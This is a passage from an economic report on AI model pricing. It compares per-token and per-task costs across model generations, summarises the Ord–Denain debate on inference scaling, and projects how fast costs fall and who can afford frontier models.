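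Part of the result comes from how the tiers are defined. A model must cost at least $5 to count as a flagship, so the flagship average can't fall below $5, however cheap the best models become. Tracking the leading models directly avoids this problem. The prices up to 2024 in the next table are from Du.

| Date | Model | Input price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | $60 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 |
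| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $10 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $5 |
| Late 2024 | OpenAI o1 | $15 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 |

The price fell sharply until late 2023 and has since moved between $5 and $15.

Costs per task moved in both directions in 2026. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, but Astra, released two days later, matched Fable 5.1's top score for little more than half the cost. On Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 17 more tasks than Opus 4.8 for about a third of the total cost. Even a threefold yearly rise would have noticeably increased these costs within a few months, and there is no sign of that.

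### Ord and Denain on the price of longer thinking

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI progress increasingly depends on spending more each time someone uses a model. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it pays for longer reasoning on every request.

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the older model Anthropic had probably built it on. Ord estimated how well Sonnet 3.7 would do if it wrote no more than the older model. Ord credited the improvement at that length to training and the rest to longer reasoning, up to about 30 times as long.

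| Test | Gain from training, in points | Gain from longer reasoning, in points | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

This comparison covers one pair of models from one company. Training also taught the model to use longer reasoning, so the two gains aren't fully separate.

Later that month, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* used a chart that OpenAI had published for o1 to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning with those from more thinking. Increasing the amount of thinking 100-fold raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. Increasing the amount of reinforcement learning 100-fold raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% that way would take a 10,000-fold increase.

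Reinforcement learning was still good value at first because it accounted for only about 1% of the cost of training. Once it costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5 ((1 + 10) ÷ (1 + 1)). Ord concluded that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over and that developers would have to rely on longer thinking.

A third essay, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December), examines whether agents were getting more expensive relative to people. METR, a research organization, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by the horizon's length to get an hourly rate.

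The models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour at their most economical, compared with $120 for a software engineer. They cost far more near their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, while o3 reached $350 at its full 1.5-hour horizon. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord called moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best agents was rising exponentially.

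That evidence has several weaknesses. Ord points out that the chart covers few models and that METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, an expensive one. The method can also overstate costs because it divides the spending limit by the model's horizon. Reaching the model's peak horizon requires a limit high enough for tasks longer than that horizon, so the result is higher than the hourly cost of a typical success.

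A higher cost per task may also mean that the tasks are longer. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from a rise in cost relative to human labor. If one model does an hour of human work for $5 and its successor does ten hours of human work for $50, the cost per task rises tenfold but the cost per hour of work stays the same. Redwood Research thinks most recent progress probably didn't come from unsustainable spending.

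Jean-Stanislas Denain replied to Ord in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). Denain agrees that longer thinking is often a cheaper way to improve results than more reinforcement learning, and that new capabilities can be expensive at first, but disagrees with Ord about how long they stay expensive. All the models in Ord's analysis of agents were among the best when they came out, so the analysis couldn't show how much cheaper the same work became later.

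Denain's main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to solve the same share. Its tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. This is equivalent to roughly fivefold a year, the low end of the 5- to 10-fold annual decline that Denain gives as the general trend.

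Denain also doubts the 10,000-fold figure because the chart behind it has few data points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and because a better training method can change the slope. In one study of smaller models, the slope for an improved method was more than twice that for a standard one.

Ord and Denain are partly describing different things. Ord mostly considers the cost of a capability when it is new, and Denain its cost a year or two later. Later evidence supports Denain on how fast costs fall, since Roodman's 13-fold a year is faster than Denain's range. Progress hasn't visibly slowed either. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. But falling costs don't help customers who move to each new model as soon as it comes out, and Ord's point about paying on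 every use still applies to them.

Denain adds that the fall in cost could slow. Models below a certain size may never make good general-purpose agents, and small models that imitate larger ones seem to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

### How long a new capability stays expensive

The next table pairs expensive models with much cheaper ones that later got similar results. The o1 prices are from Du. The figures for o3-preview, which OpenAI demonstrated but never sold, are from *Imagine if the price of oil dropped 300-fold in a single year* (Ghauri, 2025), a short commentary on public test results.

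| Expensive model | Cheaper match | Delay | Times cheaper | Compared on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3 Haiku | 12 months | 75, per token | GPQA Diamond |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Phi 4 | 7 months | 62, per token | GPQA Diamond |
| o1, September 2024 (preview) | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | 27, per input token | Mathematics and code |
| o3-preview, December 2024 | GPT-5.1 | 11 months | 300, per task | ARC-AGI puzzles |
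| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | About 1 month | 18, per run | Agents' Last Exam |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.5 months | 7, per task | Artificial Analysis index |

The delays look shorter in 2026, but the pairs were compared on different tests and their price gaps vary too much to establish a trend. A match on one test can also be misleading. Fable 5 did much better on office projects than on Agents' Last Exam, so customers who needed it for office projects may have had to wait longer for a low-cost model to match it.

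Gundlach and colleagues found a similar delay on AIME, where a model that cost $0.10 to run on the test did about as well as one from three months earlier that cost $1.00. The delay is longer for people who want to run a model on their own computer. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

### A $1,000 task in one and two years

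Suppose a frontier model can do a new kind of task for $1,000. If the price falls by a factor of *f* each year, then after *t* years it is

price = $1,000 ÷ *f*^*t*

The table uses several rates from earlier in the report. The last row starts at the 75-fold yearly rate that Roodman and Bye found for newly reached scores and slows steadily to their 4.7-fold rate after two years.

| Yearly fall | After one year | After two years | Time to fall below $100 |
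|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (Zhu) | $600 | $360 | 4.5 years |
| 5 times | $200 | $40 | 17 months |
| 13 times | $77 | $6 | 11 months |
| Fast at first, then slower | $27 | $3 | 7 months |

Zhu's rate is for tokens rather than tasks. The faster rates come from benchmarks, which may overstate how well cheap models do real work.

None of the rows includes the cost of checking the results. If a person has to spend an hour checking each result, at $100 an hour, the full cost at the 13-fold rate falls from $1,100 to $177 in a year and cannot fall below $100. After that year, a customer would save more by finding a cheaper way to check the work than by waiting for cheaper tokens.

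### Who can afford the newest models

The path also depends on chips and competition. For a fixed task, the price after a year is

new price = old price × change in cost of computing × change in markup ÷ gain from algorithms

The next table uses Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year. Its hardware figure, a 49% yearly gain in computing power per dollar, comes from Epoch AI in November 2026. The changes in scarcity rent and markup are illustrative.

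| Case | After one year | After two years | Time to fall below $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity and markup stay the same | $224 | $50 | 13 months |
| Compute stays short, and chip owners keep the gains from better hardware | $333 | $111 | 18 months |
| Capacity catches up, and prices halve in the first year as scarcity rent disappears | $112 | $25 | 9 months |
| Fewer companies reach the frontier, and a higher markup doubles prices in the first year | $447 | $100 | 18 months |

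A company that would otherwise pay a person $5,000 for the task can afford the model immediately in every case. A small business that values the task at $200 has to wait nine to 18 months.

A severe shortage could delay it further. If the cost of computing tripled in a year, the increase would cancel the whole gain from algorithms, and the task would still cost $1,000. Short-term chip rents rose faster than that in 2026, though most large buyers had longer contracts.

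Epoch AI expects that a compute crunch would raise the price of frontier access and push everyday users toward smaller models, but that these models would soon match today's frontier. Some businesses were already moving toward smaller models in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported Ramp data showing that frontier models' share of business usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. The average price businesses paid per million tokens had fallen from $1.15 in March to $0.68.

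Private users can lose access even when the list price stays the same. In September, Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) found that a $20 monthly subscription wasn't enough for normal use of either model. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if frontier costs keep rising, the best models, which many consumers can use today, may become available only to people and organizations with large budgets.

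More capacity would ease these limits. Epoch AI reports that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If algorithms also improve threefold, the world's chips could do about 14 times as much of a given kind of work as a year earlier. Prices should then fall quickly unless demand for that work grows just as fast or developers use the new chips for training.

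Cheaper chips wouldn't necessarily make the newest model cheap, though. Developers could use them for longer reasoning, as they did in 2024 and 2025, and the cost of the best result could rise again. Most customers would benefit by being able to afford the previous best model sooner.

The number of companies at the frontier could shrink if training becomes too expensive. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, or 43-fold in three years. So far the market has become less concentrated. Du estimates that its Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized companies to about five.

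If developers had fewer rivals, the delay before a cheap match arrives would probably matter more than the launch price. A company that buys ten $1,000 tasks a month spends $30,000 before the match arrives if it takes three months, and $120,000 if it takes a year. Four of the six cheap matches above came from a different company than the expensive model. A developer without close rivals would have less reason to undercut its own best product.

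A developer could also restrict who gets access, as Anthropic already does with one version of its top model. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) describes Mythos 5.2 as the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. It costs the same $8 and $40, but Anthropic sells it only to customers who pass a verification program.
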